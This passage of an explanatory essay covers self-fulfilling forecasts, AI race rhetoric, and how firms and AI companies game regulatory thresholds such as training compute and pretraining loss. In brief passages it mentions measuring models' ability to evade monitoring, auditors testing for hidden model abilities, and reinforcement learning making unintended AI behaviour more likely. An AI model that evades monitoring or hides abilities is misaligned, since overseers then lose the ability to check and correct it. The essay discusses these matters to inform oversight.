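A graph shows why there must be such a forecast. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The outcome can't be below the diagonal when the forecast is 0, or above it when the forecast is 1. If the line showing the outcome for each forecast is unbroken, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

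The curve of outcomes plotted against believed forecasts may meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, more than once. In the survey of insurers, forecasts of 15, 40 and 80 per cent would all come true if everyone believed them. A forecaster with a perfect record might therefore have determined the outcome by choosing which of these forecasts to publish.

If people respond abruptly to a forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose 90 per cent of firms will adopt an AI system unless the government restricts it. The government will do so if forecast adoption is 50 per cent or more, which cuts actual adoption to 10 per cent. A forecast below 50 per cent then leads to 90 per cent adoption, and a forecast of 50 per cent or more leads to 10 per cent, so no forecast matches the outcome. A regulator who rescues banks according to their share prices faces the same difficulty.

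*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing forecasts at random. In this example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.50. The government would stay out about half the time, so average adoption would be about 0.5, the same as the average forecast. But every forecast would be wrong by about 40 percentage points, and the coin toss would determine whether the government restricted AI. Perdomo proves that algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that are accurate in this sense, even when people respond abruptly, but also that such forecasts can be useless.

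A conditional forecast avoids the problem. The forecaster can announce that adoption will be 0.9 if the government does nothing and 0.1 if it acts, and the forecast stays true whatever the government decides.

Even if a correct unconditional forecast exists, it may be impossible to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. If only half the firms in the first example believed the forecast, and the others behaved as if it were zero, adoption would be 0.3 + 0.25p and the correct forecast would be 0.4. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of markets, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

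Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, her public forecast can be correct even when she could not have predicted the outcome privately, because her announcement determines it. The insurers are trackers.

### Forecasters who steer

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They ask what happens when a forecaster keeps updating a model with results that the model's earlier predictions helped to cause.

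If the forecaster in the adoption example starts with 0.3 and always publishes the latest result as her next forecast, her forecasts will be 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and so on, with the distance to 0.6 halving each time. At 0.6 she no longer needs to update, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. Repeated updating leads to a stable forecast if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the government example it doesn't, because her forecasts alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn from each new result also converge to stability.

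But a stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest error. Suppose the forecaster gives every firm the same probability of adopting AI, and her employer pays her to minimise the average squared error. If she says 0.6, then 60 per cent of firms adopt and the error is 0.24. If she says every firm is certain to adopt, 80 per cent do and the error falls to 0.20. Exaggerating reduces her error because it makes the firms behave more alike. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable prediction can even have the largest error of any prediction.

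Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning. They also review performative power, a measure of how far a company can steer people through its predictions. An unknown consultant who forecasts that AI will replace most office workers has very little of this power, while the head of a leading AI company, who also sells the product, may have a lot.

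The whole purpose of a prediction can be to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict a disease in order to prevent it. Nobody would judge those doctors by how many of their patients fell ill as predicted, but people often judge public warnings by whether they came true.

### Why a public warning carries so much weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who want to make the right choice but also want to choose what others choose. In an AI version of their model, each firm decides how much work to delegate. It has its own research on the best amount, and everyone can read the same public report. Let α be the precision of the report, which is one divided by the variance of its error, and β the precision of each firm's own research. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching other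 firms. The report's weight in each firm's decision is then

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If r is 0, the report gets the weight that its accuracy deserves. As r rises it gets more, because a firm that wants to know what others will do learns more from a report they have all read than from research that only it has seen. When r is 0.8, the formula gives:

| Precision of the report compared with a firm's own research | Equal | One tenth |
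|---|---|---|
| Weight the report deserves | 50% | 9% |
| Weight the report gets | 83% | 33% |
| Average squared error compared with no report | 28% lower | 56% higher |

A poor report can therefore leave firms further from the right choice than no report would, even if they all know how poor it is.

In a reply with the same main title, Svensson (2006) argued that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. In the model, making a report more precise can do harm only if firms' own research is more than eight times as precise as the report, which largely supports his argument. Morris, Shin and Tong answered that harm is possible in principle, but accepted that its size was open to debate. A warning based on a few dozen yearly observations could be that imprecise. But firms' own knowledge of where their industry is heading may be little better, and then even a rough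 warning would help them.

The effect reverses if an action is less rewarding the more others take it, as in the race between two insurers to buy an AI system. Firms then give a public report too little weight because they want to avoid doing what everyone else does.

### Whom to warn

Officials who fear that a public warning would cause panic can give it privately. Twice a year, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, look for unlikely but very damaging risks to the world economy. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) explains that the aim is to find weaknesses that could trigger a crisis, not to predict one. The two bodies present the results in confidence to about 50 ministers and central bank governors.

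The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Multilateral Surveillance* (2019) describes the drawbacks of this secrecy. Fewer than a third of member countries have direct access to the presentations, and even in those countries most senior officials do not learn what was presented. In April 2013 the exercise covered the risks of ending central banks' unusual support for markets. A month later, investors sold bonds heavily after the Federal Reserve hinted that it would reduce its support. The IMF's public report on financial stability discussed the risk only afterwards. The private warning did not prevent the sell-off, but a public warning might have started it earlier.

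People who know about a risk still have to decide what to do about it. GlobalCapital reported that Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the French central bank, called this a "social choice" for political leaders, who risk harming growth if they act too early and letting a bubble expand if they wait.

The Financial Stability Board makes some of its warnings public. In August 2026 it published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, warning of a possible disorderly fall in markets. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026), he mentioned stretched asset prices, particularly those linked to investment in AI.

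Bank stress tests, in which regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, show when publishing bad news can calm people. In May 2009 American regulators published results for 19 large banks and named ten that needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital. Naming weak banks could have started runs, but the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise themselves, and confidence improved. European regulators published the results of their own tests in July 2010. Only seven of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November their losses had helped force the country to ask for an international rescue. The American results were more convincing because they disclosed a large shortfall and were backed by government money.

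A warning system can also change behaviour without ever issuing a warning. The University of Augsburg summarises a model by Diekert and colleagues (2025) in which people use a natural resource, such as a fish stock, without knowing where its tipping point lies. With a warning system, they start more cautiously. If no warning comes, they conclude that the tipping point is probably far away and take more risks, which can make tipping more likely overall than it would be without the system. An indicator of delegation to AI that gives no warning could do more harm. The fishers' indicator does respond to the tipping point, whereas a switch driven by expectations might not affect the AI indicator at all.

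### An essay that moved share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The essay describes a scenario in which, by 2028, AI agents have replaced much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending has collapsed. The next day the Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), a columnist at TheStreet, called the essay the main reason, although Citrini had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market fall partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

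It is hard to be sure whether Citrini's essay caused the fall in share prices. According to Oninvest, every stock named in the essay fell by several per cent. But only 27 per cent of all stocks rose that day, so many companies that the essay didn't name fell as well. Investors were also nervous already. Earlier that month Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had published an essay telling white-collar workers to be afraid. It drew 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). A better test would compare the companies named in Citrini's essay with similar ones that it left out.

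TheStreet Pro noted that the essay mostly repeated familiar fears but attached dates to them. By Monday, every investor had also learned that the others were reading it. In that respect the essay worked like a sunspot, though some readers may have found its arguments convincing. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, soon published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

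A fall in share prices does not in itself fulfil a prediction of mass unemployment, but it could make that outcome more likely if managers cut staff to show investors that they were adapting to AI. It could also make it less likely if the alarm led governments to act.

### Research papers as signals to suppliers

A company can also use a public announcement to coordinate others. Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Publishing to Coordinate*, argue that large firms do this by publishing AI research. A supplier that hires AI specialists to serve a large customer will lose money if the customer abandons AI or finds another supplier. It may also need other suppliers to invest. A published paper shows all of them at once that the customer is serious about AI, which private conversations would not.

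The study covers large listed American companies from 2014 to 2019, when their annual output of AI papers rose from 2,592 to 6,609. Companies that published one standard deviation more AI papers tended to have suppliers with 7.1 per cent larger AI workforces the following year. The link was stronger for companies that had many suppliers or had worked with them only briefly, as one would expect if papers reduced uncertainty. AI patents showed no such link once the analysis controlled for papers.

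Jiao and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain the result. But a company expanding its use of AI might both publish more and ask its suppliers directly to do the same, and the study cannot rule this out. Suppliers may also have learned useful techniques from the papers.

The papers had no significant link with AI adoption by competitors. This is some evidence against the idea that a speech by the head of the largest insurer could influence the whole industry, though competitors would learn much less about a company's plans from a technical paper than from such a speech.

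### When success looks like a false alarm

When people act on a warning and prevent the predicted event, they also remove the evidence that the warning was needed. This is often called the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced that term in 1981 for a different problem, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

The best-known case is the year-2000 computer bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and there were few serious failures on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, while programmers replied that the repairs had worked, and the small number of failures is consistent with both explanations.

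Comparing countries helps a little. Italy and Russia started late and spent much less, yet they also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending elsewhere had been unnecessary, because fixing systems when they failed would often have been cheaper. But countries that did little relied less on computers and used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. Some faults that engineers missed did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

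Engineers could also set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and see whether it failed. Few other forecasters have such a test, and nobody can run one on a society that is handing its work to AI.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office faced the same problem when it reviewed the IMF's public warnings. Many of the risks in those warnings never came about, and the reviewers could not rule out that the warnings had led governments to prevent them. That explanation may be true, but anyone who has raised a false alarm could also give it.

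### Scoring a warning fairly

The excuse is much harder to abuse if forecasters record in advance what they expect to happen with and without action. Suppose an analyst warns ten industries that their training of skilled staff may collapse. She puts the chance at 60 per cent for an industry that does nothing and 10 per cent for one that subsidises training. Six industries subsidise training and four do not.

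| | Industries | Collapses expected | Collapses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid the subsidy | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Did nothing | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 3.0 | 3 |

Her conditional forecasts were about right, but someone who remembered only the 60 per cent figure would have expected six collapses and accused her of overstating the danger twofold.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups were otherwise similar. The results would understate the subsidy's effect if the industries in most danger were the most likely to pay it, and overstate the effect if the best-run industries were. A government could reduce this problem by introducing the subsidy in a random order, or by comparing industries that just met the conditions for it with those that just missed them. Help can also spread from one group to the other, as repaired software did before 2000.

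The record should define what counts as a collapse and what counts as action, and set a date for judging the forecast. This makes the measure harder to manipulate later. To test whether publication itself affects outcomes, forecasters could publish some forecasts and deposit others, sealed, with a third party. But nobody should keep a warning sealed if publishing it could prevent serious harm.

### Does talk of a race make people race?

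Claims that AI is a race, or that its spread is inevitable, are also public forecasts of what others will do. Merton described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each treats the other's defensive moves as preparations for attack and builds up its own forces, so expecting war helps cause it.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that talk of an AI race can be dangerous whether or not anyone is seriously racing, because it can raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to neglect safety. They do not measure these risks.

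In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the United States was on the losing side of a "missile gap". In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at only 10 to 25 launchers. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed to build such a large nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union built up its own forces in the meantime, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A false belief had helped to start a real competition. But the United States kept building long after it knew the gap did not exist, so rivalry between the armed services, domestic politics and fear of future Soviet missiles must have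 mattered too.

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of words. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. About two thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game, but only about one third did when they called it the Wall Street Game. *Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) tested why a name matters. Calling the game the Stock Market Game also reduced cooperation, but the effect vanished when one player moved first and the other could see the choice, so the name had changed players' expectations of each other more than their preferences.

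This suggests that talk of a race matters most when companies cannot see what their rivals are doing. But the players were strangers playing for small sums, and an AI company knows far more about its rivals than the players knew about each other. The European survey experiment on AI investment is closer to the real decision, though firms there were responding to facts about their peers, not to rhetoric.

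How long such talk would affect adoption depends on how strongly firms respond to one another. With the earlier formula, 0.3 + 0.5p, a general belief that every firm will adopt AI raises adoption to 80 per cent, but adoption gradually falls back to 60 per cent as firms correct their expectations. Adoption among the insurers would instead stay at 80 per cent, so anyone who had called the change inevitable would appear to have been right.

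### Where reassurance can work

If rivals race only because they fear each other, reassurance may stop them. It will fail if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*, because each then gains by racing, whatever the other does. The table compares that situation with an assurance game, in which each prefers to slow down if the other does. It shows invented payoffs for one of two AI companies.

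| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| This company races while its rival slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This company slows down while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do so. If talk of a race lowers each company's estimate from 80 to 50 per cent, both will race, although both would prefer that they both slow down. A credible promise, or inspections that let each see what the other is doing, could persuade them to slow down.

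A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a company that races pays a penalty of 1.5. Racing while the rival slows down is then worth 3.5, less than the 4 from slowing down together. Racing while the rival also races is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 from slowing down alone. A company will now slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so, so inspections and promises become useful. With a penalty above 2, slowing down is best whatever the rival does.

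It is hard to tell from public statements whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to control the speed of automated AI development. Such a letter can show people who would accept a slowdown that many others would too, which is valuable in an assurance game. But employees do not set company policy. Statements by chief executives are not conclusive either, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains if its rivals slow down, so it too has a reason to call for a slowdown.

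In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed binding rules and said that Anthropic would voluntarily delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay could achieve more if it led other companies to delay too, but that depends on their being in an assurance game, in which each company prefers to delay as long as the others do.

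The proposed laws would work in either game, because they would change what companies gain by racing. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Rules that cost a small company as much as a large one could protect the leaders, even if they also slowed the race. National laws would not bind companies abroad, so governments would face the same choice between racing and slowing down.

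## Indicators that trigger rules and the incentive to game them

The laws Amodei proposed would need a way to decide which companies and models they cover. Lawmakers often set a numerical threshold, and a company takes on new duties when its figure crosses it. A regulator worried about dependence on AI could likewise set a threshold for the delegated share or for an early-warning statistic. But companies that know the threshold have a reason to change their figures, which may then become a poor guide to the danger.

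### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Suppose a regulator notices that insurers who delegate at least 40 per cent of their claims to AI can rarely manage without it, and therefore requires these insurers to keep trained staff in reserve who could take over.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Economists now call this Goodhart's law. An insurer could stay within the rule by delegating only 39 per cent of its claims to AI but choosing the difficult ones, which used to keep its staff skilled. The figure would be accurate, but it would no longer show that the insurer could manage without AI.

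The American psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with corruption. Under Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a number, the more people will distort both the number and the work it is supposed to measure. In one of his examples, President Nixon's campaign against crime, police left some crimes out of the statistics and classified others as less serious. An insurer could do something similar by paying a clerk to click "approve" on the AI's decisions and reporting them as human ones.

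The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people behave differently once the policy changes. Firms that expect a tax credit in the next recession, for example, may put off investing until the credit is available. Insurers might likewise hurry to sign AI contracts before the staffing rule takes effect. They would be reporting honestly, and their figures would still measure dependence, but an analyst extrapolating from earlier years would underestimate how fast delegation was about to rise.

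These problems overlap, but they need different checks. An auditor could find the clerk's false approvals by reading the claims files. The regulator might have to make an insurer work without AI for a day to discover that it had delegated its hardest claims. Predicting the rush to sign contracts would require a model of what insurers expect.

### Why cases cluster below a line

Suppose an insurer spends 2 million a year on its reserve of staff, and lowering its reported share by x percentage points would cost it 80,000 × x². The cost grows faster than x because the first few claims are easy to relabel and later ones need more elaborate excuses.

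| True share of claims delegated | 41% | 43% | 45% | 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting just under 40% | 80,000 | 720,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,920,000 |
| Cost of keeping the reserve | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

An insurer with a true share between 40 and 45 per cent saves money by reporting a lower figure, while for one above 45 per cent it is cheaper to comply. In general, misreporting saves money up to a distance of √(C/k) from the line, where C is the cost of complying and k is the 80,000. If ten insurers have true shares in each percentage point, 60 will report a share between 39 and 40 per cent and none will report between 40 and 45. Economists call this clustering bunching.

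Many French labour rules apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusual number of firms were just below that size. The cluster alone does not show whether those firms hired fewer people or misreported their headcount. Later researchers found a much smaller cluster in payroll records than in tax returns, which suggests that many firms had under-reported their headcount.

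Bunching also removes the fluctuations that early-warning statistics depend on. An insurer whose true share moved between 41 and 44 per cent might report 39.9 every month, so the regulator would see a flat line however slowly the insurer was recovering from shocks.

### Banks on the last day of the quarter

Regulators limit how much banks can borrow by comparing their capital with their total assets. A bank with capital of 4 and assets of 100 has a ratio of 4 per cent. If it sheds 20 of its assets for the last day of the quarter, and the regulator looks only at that day, the ratio is 5 per cent. If the regulator averages assets over all 91 days, the ratio is 4.01 per cent.

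A study by Munyan for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research found that banks respond to whether regulators use a single day's figure or an average. At the end of each quarter, non-American banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from a large American market for short-term secured loans, about a tenth of the market. Many of these banks reported to regulators who used a single day's figure. American banks had less to gain from a brief withdrawal because their rules used averages.

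These banks actually shrank for a few days, whereas Lehman Brothers only made its balance sheet look smaller by recording some of its short-term borrowing as sales of assets. According to the examiner who investigated its bankruptcy, this removed about $50 billion from its accounts in the second quarter of 2008, a few months before it failed.

### Averages that imitate slowing down

An early-warning statistic can also mislead when everyone reports honestly. Suppose an industry's monthly delegated share varies randomly around its usual level, with each month independent of the last. Its lag-1 autocorrelation is 0, and its variance is σ². To smooth the figures, a statistics office publishes the average of the latest two months.

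Each average has a variance of (σ² + σ²)/4, or half of σ². Neighbouring averages share one month, which gives them a covariance of σ²/4. The autocorrelation is the covariance divided by the variance:

(σ²/4) / (σ²/2) = 0.5.

If the office started averaging halfway through a record, an analyst would see autocorrelation rise from 0 to 0.5 even though the industry had not changed. The fall in variance would be a clue that averaging caused the rise, since slowing down normally raises both variance and autocorrelation.

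If the original series has an autocorrelation of a, averaging changes it to (1 + a)/2. A real rise from 0.5 to 0.95 would appear as a rise from 0.75 to 0.975, which is half as large and easier to miss.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Several AI laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (a value adjusted during training) for each token of training data. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

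This measure appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before training begins, and because the necessary chips and electricity are hard to hide. But Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume AI becomes more capable through larger training runs. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

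In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of these advanced the frontier. In a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been proposing 10²⁵ since June, although this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

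This could have happened without anyone gaming the threshold, because companies already want to train models with less computation to save money. Suppose training efficiency triples every year, as in an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A company could then match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would restore its coverage for only about two years.

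The threshold still has some use. A reply to backslashN's Shortform (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10²⁶. If they do, a law that covers a whole company because of its largest model would still apply to Anthropic, but a law that covers each model separately would miss the smaller ones. The post itself raises a problem for international agreements, which often rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less computation, someone could train one on a cluster too small to be monitored.

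### A limit that rewards a worse score

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI.

Researchers often express the loss as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some correct words.

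An auditor would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones. If the first model instead gave one word in a hundred a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its perplexity would rise from 10 to 19.5, with little effect on most of its work. Larsen and colleagues add that it can be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have good technical reasons for training a model to predict several tokens at once, even if this worsened its perplexity. They still think the limit would be useful, because it would slow progress and companies could improve the standard over time.

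Kaplan's main objection is that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the lower-scoring model first. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people did not intend. The Lucas critique applies here because the rule would change how companies train their models.

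### A threshold that counts expected progress

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, or two years' progress in one. If models normally became 9 times as powerful in a year, they would have to become 81 times as powerful in that time. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

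The word "expect" matters because measurements lag behind events. Suppose the pace of progress is 1 at the start and rises by 0.1 each month. It reaches 2 after ten months, but an analyst who averages the pace over the previous twelve months gets 2 only after sixteen months, when the pace is already 2.6. A company that could forecast the pace three months ahead would act after seven months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in its share prospectus that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it happened.

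On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Observed progress was close to the threshold, but exactly how close is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

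People who applied the same rule reached different verdicts. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its review of the report's section on automated research (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it.

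A threshold based on expectations gives the company even more discretion, because outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models, and that the prospectus did not give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic declared the threshold met too early, too late or on time.

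The company can also change the threshold. It revised the wording in April and again in July 2026, when it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace is steady or slowing. It acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. The changes may well have been improvements, but a company that can change its own threshold has less need to manipulate its figures.

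Anthropic also has limited reason to avoid this threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, crossing it commits the company to pursue goals in its own safety roadmap, including better security and closer monitoring of its AI development. Anthropic has not promised to meet its stricter recommendations for the whole industry if competitors do not. If a law stopped training at the same threshold, a company would have far more to lose from its own forecast.

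### Remedies and their costs

Using several indicators makes it harder to game any one of them. Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan suggests tracking models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power.

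A regulator has to decide how to combine several indicators into one rule. Suppose each of three indicators independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If any one of them can trigger the rule, the chance of a false alarm is 14 per cent. If all three are needed to trigger it, false alarms almost disappear, but a company can escape the rule by falsifying a single figure. Requiring two out of three keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent, and a company whose indicators all show danger would have to falsify two figures to escape. But the regulator would miss a danger that showed up in only one indicator.

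Random audits make misreporting riskier. In the insurance example, suppose the regulator audits a tenth of insurers each year and fines every cheat it catches 10 million. This adds an expected 1 million to the cost of misreporting, so misreporting pays only within 3.5 points of the line instead of 5. For banks, averaging is simpler than surprise inspections. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided that large banks should also disclose averages of daily figures for short-term secured lending. Audits of AI training would need more expertise, because auditors would have to read the code and data and test whether a model had hidden abilities.

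Outside reviewers can find mistakes even when nobody is cheating. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. But companies can put conditions on access. Anthropic could veto or redact a review of misalignment risks by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), although it made no redactions. If a company redacts the evidence, the public has to trust the reviewer, who may need the company's permission to do another review. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would help the evaluators, but the public still wouldn't see the evidence.

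Regulators could also replace the single threshold with duties that increase gradually. Suppose the cost of the staff reserve rises steadily from nothing at a delegated share of 30 per cent to 2 million at 50 per cent. Each point an insurer hides now saves it 100,000. Hiding costs the same as before, so the most profitable amount to hide is about 0.6 points. The cluster disappears, but nearly every insurer in the range understates its share a little. A regulator could correct for such a small, uniform error more easily than for a cluster, though gradual duties are harder to write into law and enforce. Anthropic's policy suggests a simpler version, with earlier thresholds that trigger lighter duties.

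Finally, regulators can keep some criteria secret. The Federal Reserve long withheld the full details of its bank stress-test models, partly so that banks could not arrange their assets to suit the test. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that banks could not plan for requirements they could not see, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models. Secrecy also gives officials more discretion and favors anyone who learns the criteria from a former official. A regulator of AI could reduce these problems by publishing the duties and indicators but keeping audit dates and exact test questions secret.
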